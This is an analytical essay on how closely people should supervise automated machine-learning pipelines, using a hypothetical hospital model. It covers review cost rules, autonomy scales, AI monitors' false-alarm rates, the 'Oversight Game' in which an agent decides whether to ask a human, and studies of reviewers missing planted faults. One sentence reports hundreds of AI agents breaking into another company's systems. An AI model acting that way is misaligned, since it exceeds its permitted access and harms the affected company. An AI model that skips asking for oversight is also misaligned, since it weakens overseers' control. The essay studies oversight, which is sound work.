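People have largely stopped checking the output of some tools. Chan and colleagues compare AI to high-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software than they could in low-level instructions and still have it behave roughly as they intended. Few developers inspect the low-level instructions that a compiler produces from their code. This is reasonable because compiler bugs are rare, though they can cause subtle problems. If agents became as dependable, reviewing each change might be as wasteful as reading a compiler's output. The comparison is weaker when an agent has to interpret a vague request, because a programming language has fixed rules that define a correct translation.

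Human intervention can also make results worse. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. Reviewers can also reject good work. If the company's reviewers wrongly rejected 5 per cent of sound changes, then among 200 changes from the older agent they would catch 4.8 faults and reject 9.6 sound changes, or two for every fault caught. With the newer agent they would reject four for every fault caught. Reviewing the newer agent's changes would therefore do more harm than good if losing a sound change were more than about a quarter as bad as letting a faulty one through.

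More automation can also help the people who remain. Balfe and colleagues' *Impact of Automation* found that perceived workload in a complex control task fell as automation increased, even during disruptions. Performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. This doesn't directly contradict Bainbridge, because a disruption to the work is different from a failure of the automation.

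Machine work can also be easier to audit than human work. Agents leave extensive logs and written reasoning, and a company can record everything they do, which would be impractical and socially unacceptable with employees. Such records helped when Luo's team tried to detect flawed research projects. But somebody has to examine the records, and when a system makes 1,000 changes a day, its logs are as hard to keep up with as the changes themselves.

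AI could do much of that examination. Infocom reports that after hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, independent investigators needed AI to analyse what the agents had done. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta and a co-author of the paper, argues that monitoring agents already requires AI because people can't keep up.

An automated checker is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the agent it checks. Suppose a quarter of the newer agent's faults come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares. If the checker misses all of those and catches 90 per cent of the rest, it would catch 67.5 per cent of all faults. About 5.7 a day would still escape, compared with 3.2 under the older agent. Somebody also has to notice when the checker stops working, which is the same question Bainbridge raised about alarms.

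### What would decide the question

All five arguments make predictions that organisations could test, and each could be true of one pipeline and false of another.

| Argument | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More output | Count the faults that reach users as output grows | The total stays level or falls |
| Higher stakes | Compare the harm from each escaped fault before and after people give the system more authority | The average harm doesn't rise |
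| Carry-over | Trace each known fault through later models | Staff find faults before the next model inherits them |
| Bad goals | Have domain experts judge models that score well, without seeing the scores | Stronger searches produce models that the experts also prefer |
| Lost skill and awareness | Plant faults for staff who do the work themselves and for staff who only monitor | Both groups catch the same share and recover equally fast |

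Comparing people working with AI against AI working alone would also help, but what the result means depends on what the people do. Chan and colleagues point out that if people mainly supervise and the team outperforms the AI alone, their oversight is adding something. If the people and the AI simply divide the tasks, a better result is not evidence about the value of oversight. CSET recommends collecting indicators of progress more systematically, because current benchmarks are not enough to track how far AI research is automated.

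Some of the disagreement is about values. Data can show how many faults an extra day of review would prevent, but not whether preventing them is worth the delay. The hospital might find that its model misses fewer patients when doctors can't override it, and still keep the override because it wants a doctor to be responsible for each patient's care.

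## How much supervision should each stage of the pipeline get?

How closely a step needs watching depends on how likely it is to go wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether anyone could catch the mistake in time. These factors differ between stages, and often within a single stage. If the hospital asked its safety officer to approve every step its system takes, or none of them, deleting a duplicate row would get the same supervision as releasing a new model to the wards.

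### Types and levels of automation

Engineers have often ranked automation on a single scale. Sheridan and Verplank's well-known scale has ten levels. At the bottom a person does everything, in the middle the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at the top the computer decides and acts without regard to anyone. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) lets the level differ between four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

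To maintain the hospital's model, software could collect every laboratory result and test for drift, a person could decide whether to retrain, and software could then install the new version. This arrangement has no obvious level on a single scale, because the decision is manual and the other three functions are almost fully automatic. All five stages of the pipeline involve the same four functions, so the hospital has about twenty levels to set.

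Parasuraman and colleagues would choose levels of automation mainly by their effect on people: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. They put the reliability of the automation and the risks of its decisions second. That order makes sense for designing an operator's job, but the risks have to come first when deciding whether anyone needs to look at a particular step.

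Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that models of this kind describe what operators do in complex workplaces, where outcomes depend on more than human information processing. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) discusses related criticisms of autonomy levels, including operators' loss of awareness, changes in context, and trust. It traces many of the problems to the idea of a single loop that a person is either inside or outside. The safety officer might be outside the nightly retraining loop but inside a monthly one for deciding whether that retraining should continue. The four functions are therefore more useful as a checklist of where supervision can differ than as a prediction of how well people will supervise.

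### Two scales for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers designed it to operate without its user. The paper's five levels each correspond to a different role for the user.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps when asked, while the user plans the work | Control the whole workflow |
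| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
| Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for advice | Pause the agent and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
| Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Accept or reject actions, supply passwords and list beforehand what needs approval |
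| Observer | Works alone throughout | Read the logs and shut everything down |

On this view, developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and a more capable agent doesn't have to get a higher one. An excellent agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy, while a simple one that runs calculations in the background all day has a lot.

*A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the car industry's levels of driving automation to agents that manage, prepare and analyse data. The levels differ in who organises the work, carries it out, supervises it and is accountable for it. At L0 people do everything. An L1 agent answers questions, and an L2 agent carries out steps in a pipeline that people have organised. At L3 the agent organises the pipeline itself under human supervision. At L4 it works without supervision and looks for problems worth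 solving, and at L5 it invents new methods. According to the survey, the field is now moving from L2 to L3.

The two scales use the same numbers for different things. At level 4 of the user-role scale, a person still signs off on consequential actions, but at L4 of the data-agent scale, nobody supervises. If a supplier had sold the hospital a "level 4 agent", the hospital couldn't have told from the label whether a person had to approve the agent's consequential actions.

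Neither scale measures stakes or reversibility. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* does consider stakes in its advice on where a level fits, saying that the operator role suits high-stakes work that needs expertise and the approver role suits large numbers of minor decisions. But an approver depends on the agent to recognise which actions are consequential, and the essay leaves open how the agent could do so reliably. An observer can switch the agent off, but that doesn't restore a deleted archive. On the data-agent scale, an unsupervised agent would be at L4 whether it tunes a database's memory settings or deletes patient records.

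The essay also proposes "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which a given agent may operate in a given environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or surroundings. Evaluators would find the level by running the agent alone, then adding human involvement until it reached a chosen success rate. This measures how much help the agent needs to finish its tasks, but not how closely people should supervise those tasks, because an agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time might fail harmlessly in the other 5 per cent or wipe a database.

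### When a review is worth its cost

A simple calculation brings the stakes back in. Let p be the chance that a step contains a harmful error, d the chance that a reviewer catches such an error, L the loss avoided by catching it, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the organisation pays c and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. The review is the cheaper option when

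p × d × L > c.

Suppose a review costs $60 of an expert's time. The other numbers here are also invented.

| Step | p | d | L | p × d × L | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One setting in a model search | 0.05 | 0.6 | $500 | $15 | Skip the review |
| A release to the wards | 0.01 | 0.5 | $200,000 | $1,000 | Review |
| The same release with a reviewer who can't see the evidence | 0.01 | 0.02 | $200,000 | $40 | Find a better check |

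The release is one-fifth as likely as the search setting to contain a harmful error, but reviewing it is far more worthwhile because an error there would do much more harm.

In the last row the review costs more than it saves, because it removes only $40 of the $2,000 expected loss from an unguarded release. If the hospital applied the rule mechanically, it would drop the review and still face the full expected loss. It needs a more effective check, such as running the new version silently beside the old one for two weeks and comparing when each would have alerted the nurses. If this trial cost $400 and raised d to 0.5, it would save $600 more than it cost. If no affordable check works, the hospital can start with a single ward to limit the loss, or keep the old version.

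Nobody knows p, d or L exactly, but rough estimates are often enough. The deployment review is worth almost 17 times its cost, so the estimates could be badly wrong without changing the decision. The search review is a closer call, worth doing only if a bad setting would cost more than $2,000. Measuring d takes experiments in which researchers know where the errors are.

The $60 leaves out some costs. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound releases and each rejection causes $2,000 of delay, each review costs about $99 more. Unnecessary reviews can also weaken the necessary ones. If the safety officer checked 20 search settings a week, the hospital would lose $900 on those checks. If they also tired her enough to lower her d for the weekly release from 0.5 to 0.3, the hospital would lose another $400.

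The rule also gives the wrong answer if the organisation counts only its own losses. A hospital that expected a bad release to cost it $5,000 in compensation would value the review at $25 and skip it, although the patients would bear most of the harm. L has to include that harm, and people will disagree about its value in dollars. For outcomes that no saving could justify, setting a limit on the risk makes more sense than weighing average costs.

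### Approval gates, sampling, alarms and rollback

An approval gate is the only one of the four common methods that requires a person to judge every action before the pipeline takes it. Each approval takes staff time and delays the work.

Checking a random sample takes less work than checking everything, and it lets reviewers estimate how common errors are. Suppose a cleaning script corrupts 3 per cent of the rows in a table. An analyst who compares 100 random rows with the original records has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one corrupted row, since 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. If the script corrupts only one row in 1,000, her chance falls to about 10 per cent. Sampling is therefore a good way to find frequent faults, but it can easily miss a rare one that would be disastrous.

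Monitoring by exception depends on accurate alarms. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested five AI models as supervisors that could intervene at checkpoints while other agents worked. The supervisors raised false alarms in 21 of the 149 cases (14 per cent) where the agent's run succeeded. The rate was 18 per cent for a Qwen model's runs and 8 per cent for those of three weaker models, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a false-alarm rate measured on one agent will hold for another. The two best supervisors, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also did the most reasoning at each checkpoint. The ranking of the five stayed the same at every penalty for interruption that the researchers tried.

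An alarm with a similar false-alarm rate could make reviewing part of the model search worthwhile. Suppose the search tries 1,000 settings, 50 of them harmful, and the alarm flags 80 per cent of the harmful ones and 14 per cent of the rest.

| | Review everything | Review flagged settings |
|---|---|---|
| Settings reviewed | 1,000 | 173 |
| Cost of review | $60,000 | $10,380 |
| Harmful settings caught | 30 | 24 |
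| Loss avoided | $15,000 | $12,000 |

Reviewing the flagged settings saves slightly more than it costs if the alarm costs less than about $1.60 per setting to run. The review is worthwhile because 23 per cent of the flagged settings are harmful, compared with 5 per cent of all settings. But the alarm misses ten harmful settings, and nobody would learn about them without also reviewing a sample of the unflagged ones.

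Rollback, or restoring an earlier state, lowers L. If a bad model does $10,000 of harm a day and staff take 20 days to notice and remove it, the loss is $200,000. If they take two days, the loss is $20,000, and the review before release is worth $100 instead of $1,000. If they take one day, the review is worth $50, which is less than it costs. Quick, reliable rollback can replace an approval gate, but only where the harm stops once the faulty system is removed and people can repair the damage already done.

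| Stage | Approval gate | Random sampling | Monitoring by exception | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineering | For rules that every later model will inherit | Compare rows with the original records | Flag missing columns and impossible values | Works if the raw data survive, but staff must retrain any affected models |
| Model search | For the measure of success, the budget and the end of the search | Read a few experiments in full | Flag crashes, implausible scores and attempts to open the test set | Almost free, because a bad candidate can go in the bin |
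| Deployment | For every release that could seriously harm patients | Check individual alerts after release, not a sample of releases | Useful in a silent trial, too late for patients the live model has missed | Stops the harm without undoing it |
| Maintenance | For changes to features, alert thresholds or definitions | Review some low-scoring patients every month | Flag drift and large differences between versions | Works unless the wards have changed since the old version |

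### Data engineering and model search

The loss from a data error depends on how much later work uses the data. If staff had to retrain six models at $5,000 each because the cleaning script dropped every patient transferred from another hospital, L would be $30,000. With p at 0.05 and d at 0.6, a review would be worth $900. At the same p and d, reviewing a spelling correction to a ward's name in one row would be worth 30 cents if a mistake cost $10. The hospital should put a gate in front of the exclusion and review only a sample of the spelling corrections, although both tasks belong to data engineering.

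In a model search, most candidates need no human review because the system can discard them at almost no cost. But the search can't correct its own measure of success, so a clinician should approve the measure before the search begins. An analyst should also read a few experiments in full to see how the agent is raising the score. Alarms can monitor the rest. The $500 loss figure holds only if the agent can do nothing worse than waste computing time. If it can send patient data outside the building or buy more computing power, those actions should be banned or require separate approval.

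Some automated research systems already vary human oversight by stage. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a pipeline for empirical economics in which a person chooses the research question at the start and decides at the end whether to publish. Agents do the work in between, including the statistics, the draft and an automated review. In 12 of 14 runs, the system got from checking the data to a reviewed manuscript with no other human intervention. Each run cost $0.80 to $1.50 in language-model fees, so paying a researcher to prevent a wasted run would make little sense.

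The system also runs an automatic check before the first gate. An agent lists the available variables and examines gaps and distributions before another agent proposes any questions. With this information, 69 of 79 proposed questions (87 per cent) were feasible, compared with 34 of 82 (41 per cent) without it. The researcher can then spend her time judging whether a question is worth asking instead of checking whether the data set contains the right columns. Zhu and Wang evaluated feasibility, completion, revisions and cost, but not how often the publication gate stops a bad paper. Review at that gate is difficult because any mistake the agents made in the statistics has to be caught in a single reading at the end.

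### Deployment and maintenance

A release to the wards needs a gate because the other methods mostly act after patients have been exposed to the fault. Checking only a sample of releases would save little work and leave most of them unchecked. The other methods become much more useful if the hospital releases the model gradually. During a silent trial, an alarm can reveal a fault while nurses still rely on the old version, and starting on one ward limits the harm from any fault the trial missed. The officer at the gate then has evidence to judge, which raises d, and her mistakes would do less harm.

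Maintenance involves many similar decisions, so requiring a person to approve each one soon becomes expensive. If the system retrains every night, reviewing each new version would cost $21,900 a year, or $60 per review. Suppose a routine update has a one in 1,000 chance of a harmful error, the reviewer would catch half of those errors, and a bad update does $10,000 of harm before the staff reverse it. Each review would then prevent an average of $5 of harm. The hospital could deploy routine updates automatically if the new version's scores stay close to the old one's, and require approval when an update adds a feature, moves the alert threshold or changes what the model predicts.

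But small changes can add up. If each nightly version may differ by 1 per cent from the one before, the model could change a great deal in three months without any single update setting off the alarm. The hospital should therefore also compare each version with the last one that a person approved. It should check a sample of low-scoring patients every month too, because a lack of alarms could mean either that the ward is quiet or that the alarm has stopped working.

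Rollback gets harder with time. A version from last week will probably still work, but one from before the laboratory changed its equipment may be worse than the faulty model it replaces. Engineers need to test the older versions on current data if they intend to rely on them.

### Agents that learn when to ask

In all these arrangements, people decide beforehand where the checks go. An alternative is to train the agent to recognise when it needs one. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game between an agent and a human overseer. An existing AI system, left unchanged, proposes an action. The agent's control layer then chooses either to "play", which carries out the action, or to "ask". At the same time, the person chooses to "trust" or to "oversee". The person can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the person oversees. Otherwise,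 the proposed action goes ahead.

Both players receive the same reward at each step:

reward = −λ × (unsafe action) − c_ask × (agent asks) − c_over × (person oversees)

Each bracket equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty λ makes both players avoid unsafe actions, and the two costs discourage needless questions and supervision. If oversight always prevents the unsafe action, and the players consider only the current step, oversight is worthwhile when p × λ is greater than c_ask + c_over. This is the review rule with d equal to 1.

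The paper's main theorem gives a condition under which an agent's wish for more autonomy can't hurt the person. It applies to games in which the long-run value to each player splits into a shared part, Φ, and a private part, U, that the player's own behaviour can't affect:

value to agent = Φ + U_agent
value to person = Φ + U_person

Suppose the agent switches from asking to playing in one situation and gains by it. The private part of its payoff hasn't changed, so Φ must have risen. The person's payoff changes by the same rise in Φ, plus any change in U_person. Overman and Bayati assume that U_person doesn't fall when the agent asks less often, so the person is no worse off.

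That assumption can fail when being asked has value of its own. A safety officer who rarely gets questions may lose the skill to answer them, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. The assumption always holds when both players share a reward, but the theorem is then nearly trivial, because anything that raises one player's score also raises the other's. How useful the theorem is in practice depends on whether the reward includes everything the person cares about.

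Two further theorems use the shared reward. Under the first, if the players have a completely safe way of working together, they also have one that needs the least oversight, and neither player can reduce that oversight alone without making the system unsafe. The second limits how much the corrections can reduce task performance. If each correction lowers performance by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε / (1 − γ), where γ is each step's weight relative to the one before. The guarantee can be quite loose, since with ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.99 the limit is 10, as large as the whole reward for reaching the goal in the researchers' first experiment.

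In that experiment, a simulated agent learned the quickest route across a grid, and the researchers then put lava in three places along it. The overseer could recognise lava but didn't know the route, and corrected the agent with random safe moves. The penalty was 50 points for an unsafe move and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, so by the one-step rule oversight is worthwhile once the risk of an unsafe move is above 0.4 per cent. Unsafe moves fell from about 15 per cent to zero during training, and the agent still reached the goal. Each player's rate of intervention fell from about 50 to 28 per cent.

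The more realistic test used 144 scenarios in which an assistant with access to tools received an incomplete instruction. In one, the user asked it to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying what to buy or how much. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and one as the "human" overseer, on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30. Averaged over ten training runs, the agent asked at 99.4 per cent of the risky steps and 3.9 per cent of the safe ones. The overseer stepped in at 99.8 per cent of the risky steps and 2.7 per cent of the safe ones.

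These figures show that two models can learn to coordinate, but they don't show how well a person would supervise. The researchers had marked which steps were risky and built the scenarios so that asking and overseeing together always led to a safe next step. A real reviewer may look at a dangerous action and approve it. People also tire, and a plain-language summary of *The Oversight Game* says the problem to solve is that people stop giving useful answers if an AI system asks too often. Yet the model applies a fixed penalty to each question, so its overseer never gets worse at answering. Even a low rate of needless questions can be a burden, since 3.9 per cent of 1,000 safe steps is 39 interruptions.

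The person in the game also can't stop an agent that chooses not to ask. Overman and Bayati designed the game this way to study what would lead an agent to defer when nobody can force it to. They are concerned with people who trust a system too much or can't keep up with it, not with an agent trying to escape control. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Blueprint for Keeping Humans in Control of AI* describes a separate framework by the same researchers, in which pools of human or AI supervisors would oversee models that the user doesn't fully trust.

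Players in the original game also have no private information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds it. The agent may know more about what an action will do, and the person knows more about what she wants. When the agent asks her a question, she may learn from the question itself that the agent has seen a reason for doubt. But she still can't override an action that the agent takes without asking.

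The agent that added the blood-gas feature to version 7 of the hospital's model saw the validation score go up and had no reason to suspect a problem, so it probably wouldn't have asked. The hospital could train its agent to ask about choices that staff already know are sensitive, such as the warning time or the exclusion of a group of patients. It should keep the gate before release outside the agent's control, so that the review happens whether or not the agent sees a need for it.

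## How well do human supervisors catch errors in experiments?

A gate before release protects the hospital's patients only if the reviewer notices what is wrong. In the rule for deciding when a review is worth its cost, d is the chance that she does. A hospital that overestimates d will pay for reviews that catch very little. Controlled experiments give some guidance on d, because researchers who plant a fault know what a reviewer should find.

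Much of this research concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, or to miss problems the system did not flag. Acting on the system's wrong advice is a commission error, as when the safety officer releases version 7 because the system recommends it. Failing to act because no alarm sounded is an omission error, as when a laboratory feed breaks, the drift detector doesn't flag it, and nobody looks at the feed for a week. Examining every recommendation more closely would reduce commission errors, but it wouldn't reveal the broken feed, because the system made no recommendation about it.

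People can also reject good advice. *Advancing Cognitive Pairwise Comparisons for Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence and Data Science* (Yuen, 2026) summarises experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes strongly avoided it, but were more willing to use it if they could modify it slightly. A detection rate (d) means little without the rate of false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a d of 1 and is useless.

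### Building models with and without automation

*AutoDS* (2021) reports an experiment with 30 professional data scientists from a multinational IT company. They had half an hour to build a model that predicts heart disease from the records of 303 patients. Half of the participants, chosen at random, wrote Python code in a notebook that already contained the data and an outline of the steps. The other half used AutoDS, a prototype that prepares data, builds up to eight models and ranks them.

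Of the 15 people who wrote code, seven made a mistake that invalidated their score. Two had not set aside any test data, and others reported a different measure from the one they were told to use. None of the 15 AutoDS users made such a mistake. If the tool had made no difference, all seven mistakes would have fallen in the same group only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

The AutoDS users also submitted slightly better models, with an average ROC AUC of 0.919, against 0.899 for the eight notebook users with valid scores. ROC AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. But the AutoDS users were less confident in their models, at 2.4 on a five-point scale compared with 3.3. Their trust in automated tools in general rose from 2.7 to 3.5 over the session, so their doubts seem to have been about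 the particular model. The researchers suggest that the notebook users were more confident because they had put in more effort. If so, confidence is a poor guide to which models need checking, since all the invalid scores came from the more confident group.

The experiment shows that automation can prevent routine mistakes. It doesn't show whether people catch the tool's mistakes, because the researchers didn't plant any. The AutoDS users spent much of their time checking, including an average of almost ten minutes comparing the ranked models. Seven of them edited the generated code, which improved the score for two and lowered it for two. Seven of the 15 submitted a model that scored lower than the best one available, some because they had already put work into it. This was not necessarily a bad choice, because with only 303 patients, small differences in score may be due to chance.

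People who examined more models in detail tended to submit better ones, but this is weak evidence that supervision helps, because the analysis fitted 11 factors to 15 people, too few to tell which factors mattered. The task was also much simpler than a real project, since the data were tidy and nobody had to deploy anything. A real project can require recognising that a blood-gas test means a doctor is already worried, which software can't do as easily as it can enforce a split between training and test data.

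### Faults planted in the data

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested more directly whether data scientists notice faults. They altered some of the features in US census records from 1994 and trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then explored the data and a model with one of two interpretability tools, which show how each feature affects the predictions. One tool used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so each curve can be plotted and inspected. The other, SHAP, can explain more complex models by splitting each prediction into contributions from each feature.

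| Planted fault | Data scientists who noticed |
|---|---|
| The average age, 38, replaces the true age of 10 per cent of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Education appears twice, as two separate features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours are grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Federal employees appear under three different names | 1 of 11 |

Overall, the 11 data scientists noticed the planted faults in 11 of 44 chances, or 25 per cent. They did better on two broader questions. Ten raised doubts about using a model trained on 1994 data today, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model.

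The study made errors fairly easy to detect because each question directed participants to the affected feature, and Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7, but one who noticed that age 38 had a strong positive effect on income concluded, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The hospital's analysts could make the same mistake if software had filled in missing blood tests with the ward average and the chart showed a jump in risk at exactly that value.

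Because only 11 people took part, the four successes are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 11 and 69 per cent. A review can be worthwhile even if its detection rate is low. If one release in 100 contains an error that would do $200,000 of harm, the expected harm is $2,000 per release. A $60 review that catches a quarter of such errors prevents $500 of that harm on average. The other $1,500 remains, so the hospital shouldn't treat a release as safe just because someone has reviewed it.

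More reviewers would help if they worked independently. If each caught 25 per cent of faults, eight would together catch about 90 per cent. For a fault as hard to notice as the duplicate names, which only one person in 11 spotted, eight reviewers would have about a 53 per cent chance of catching it. In practice they would do worse, because people who look at the same misleading chart tend to miss the same things.

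Kaur and colleagues followed up with a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience. Some saw the real charts, while others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. The rearranged charts made people less confident in the model, but not significantly more likely to voice a suspicion or less willing to deploy it. Across all the groups, about two thirds rated the model as ready for deployment. Many relied on intuition and on the performance figures, which looked good because both models in the study were about 90 per cent accurate on the test data. The performance figures for version 7 of the hospital's model would have reassured them too.

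The respondents faced no consequences for recommending deployment and couldn't run any checks themselves, so the survey may exaggerate how careless they would be at work. Experience seems to help, since the more experienced data scientists were less biased towards deploying the model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji et al., 2026) reports a similar difference among 23 data scientists. Novices used interpretable models out of curiosity, while experts were motivated by efficiency and caution.

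### Learning with an AI assistant

If experience makes people better supervisors, it matters whether they can still gain it while AI does much of the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn Trio, an unfamiliar programming library, with or without an AI assistant. Each developer had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks, then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the library's concepts.

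The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen developer without the assistant would outscore one with it about 70 per cent of the time. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

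The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which may explain the difference. Debugging is the skill a supervisor most needs when an agent's code is wrong.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
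|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

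The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33 per cent, and the 12 in the last three about 69 per cent. But the researchers randomised access to the assistant, not how people used it, so stronger programmers may have asked better questions. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which uses the experiment to support its own study of skill formation, also cautions that the groups are small and that Shen and Tamkin report no formal test of where the effect is concentrated.

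The study measured what people learned in about an hour. It doesn't show whether a skilled engineer loses old knowledge by supervising agents, or how much of the gap would remain after a month of work with Trio. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an older model. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chatbot would, because people don't have to think through each question they ask, but they didn't test this.

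In a data science study by Wiles and colleagues, cited by Shen and Tamkin, AI improved the technical abilities of non-technical consultants, but the improvement disappeared when they lost access to the AI. A ward manager who has built several models with an agent's help may therefore be no better prepared to check the next one.

An organisation that wants to know what its staff can do without AI may have to monitor them while they work. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings.

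### Taking over when automation fails

The lumberjack effect, in which people who rely on more automation do worse when it fails, comes from Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues' 2014 analysis of 18 studies. For each study, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means performance always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell. The average correlation was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand.

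The drop after a breakdown was much steeper, at −0.90, in studies where the extra automation went from analysing information to choosing or carrying out an action. This suggests that the hospital's system should show the safety officer how versions 6 and 7 differ and let her choose, instead of presenting version 7 for approval. But the figure is based on very little evidence, because only two of the six studies that made this comparison measured how people performed after a breakdown.

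These correlations show the direction of an effect but not its size, and most of the studies used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results apply to complex workplaces and would rather derive design principles from observing those workplaces.

The kind of failure also differs. A complete breakdown is hard to miss, so what matters is whether the operator can still do the job. The equivalent in a pipeline would be an agent that crashes halfway through a project and leaves an analyst to finish it. The agent that added the blood-gas feature kept working and reported a higher score, so the officer had to discover the failure before she could take over.

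### When a person has the last word

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95 per cent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a reviewer does at an approval gate.

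The pooled effects below are in standard deviations, and a negative number means that the combination did worse.

| Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

On average, people and AI working together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one set of experiments, an AI spotting fake hotel reviews was right 73 per cent of the time, people were right 55 per cent of the time, and the two together were right 69 per cent of the time. In classifying pictures of birds, an AI with the same accuracy was paired with people who were right 81 per cent of the time alone, and together they were right 90 per cent of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that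 people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

The hospital's safety officer may know less than the system about choosing hyperparameters but more about why doctors order certain tests. If the suggested explanation is right, she should make the final decision on the features but not on the hyperparameters. The pooled results can't confirm this, because most of the experiments compared people and AI on a whole decision rather than its parts. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate subtasks in advance. Their combined effect was positive, at 0.22, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

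Results also depended on the type of task. Human-AI combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations when people chose between fixed options and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as text or images. The gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two types of task was. Writing code with an agent is closer to creating something, whereas approving the finished code is a choice between fixed options. On this evidence, a person may contribute more during the work than by approving the result afterwards.

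But most of these experiments counted all mistakes equally, whereas some of a supervisor's mistakes do far more harm than others. Suppose the safety officer delays four sound releases, at a cost of $2,000 each, and stops one that would have done $200,000 of harm. If she were scored on accuracy, she would appear to do worse than no supervisor, with four wrong decisions out of five instead of one, even though she saved the hospital $192,000.

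### From one planted fault to a whole pipeline

A reviewer catches an error only if she looks at the right place and then recognises what she sees:

d = (chance of examining the faulty step) × (chance of recognising the fault there)

Kaur and colleagues mainly measured the second factor, the chance of recognising a fault once it is in view, because their questions led people to the right feature. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, one of which contains a fault, and an analyst has time to read 20 at random. She has a 10 per cent chance of examining the faulty step. If she recognises the fault a quarter of the time when she examines that step, her overall chance of detecting it, d, is 2.5 per cent. A filter that directed her to the faulty step 80 per cent of the time would raise d to 20 per cent.

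Some faults arise from a combination of steps. Adding a blood-gas feature is reasonable if the model is meant to describe how ill patients are now. It becomes a fault only because of a much earlier decision that alerts should give staff new information. A reviewer who reads each step separately could approve them all.

Errors are also much rarer in a good pipeline than in most experiments. The AI in the hotel and bird studies was wrong about 27 times in 100, so people had many chances to see it fail. If the hospital releases one version a week and one in 100 has a harmful error, the officer will encounter such an error about once every two years. She therefore has less reason to expect an error and less practice in recognising one.

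Delay makes this worse, because the safety officer may not find out for months whether a decision was right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the work of Vaccaro and colleagues, argues that people need conditions that help them learn in order to adapt how they work with AI, and calls for experiments that test such learning directly. A reviewer in a laboratory can get feedback after each case, but the safety officer's feedback is a monthly count of missed patients, which also depends on staffing, admissions and the weather.

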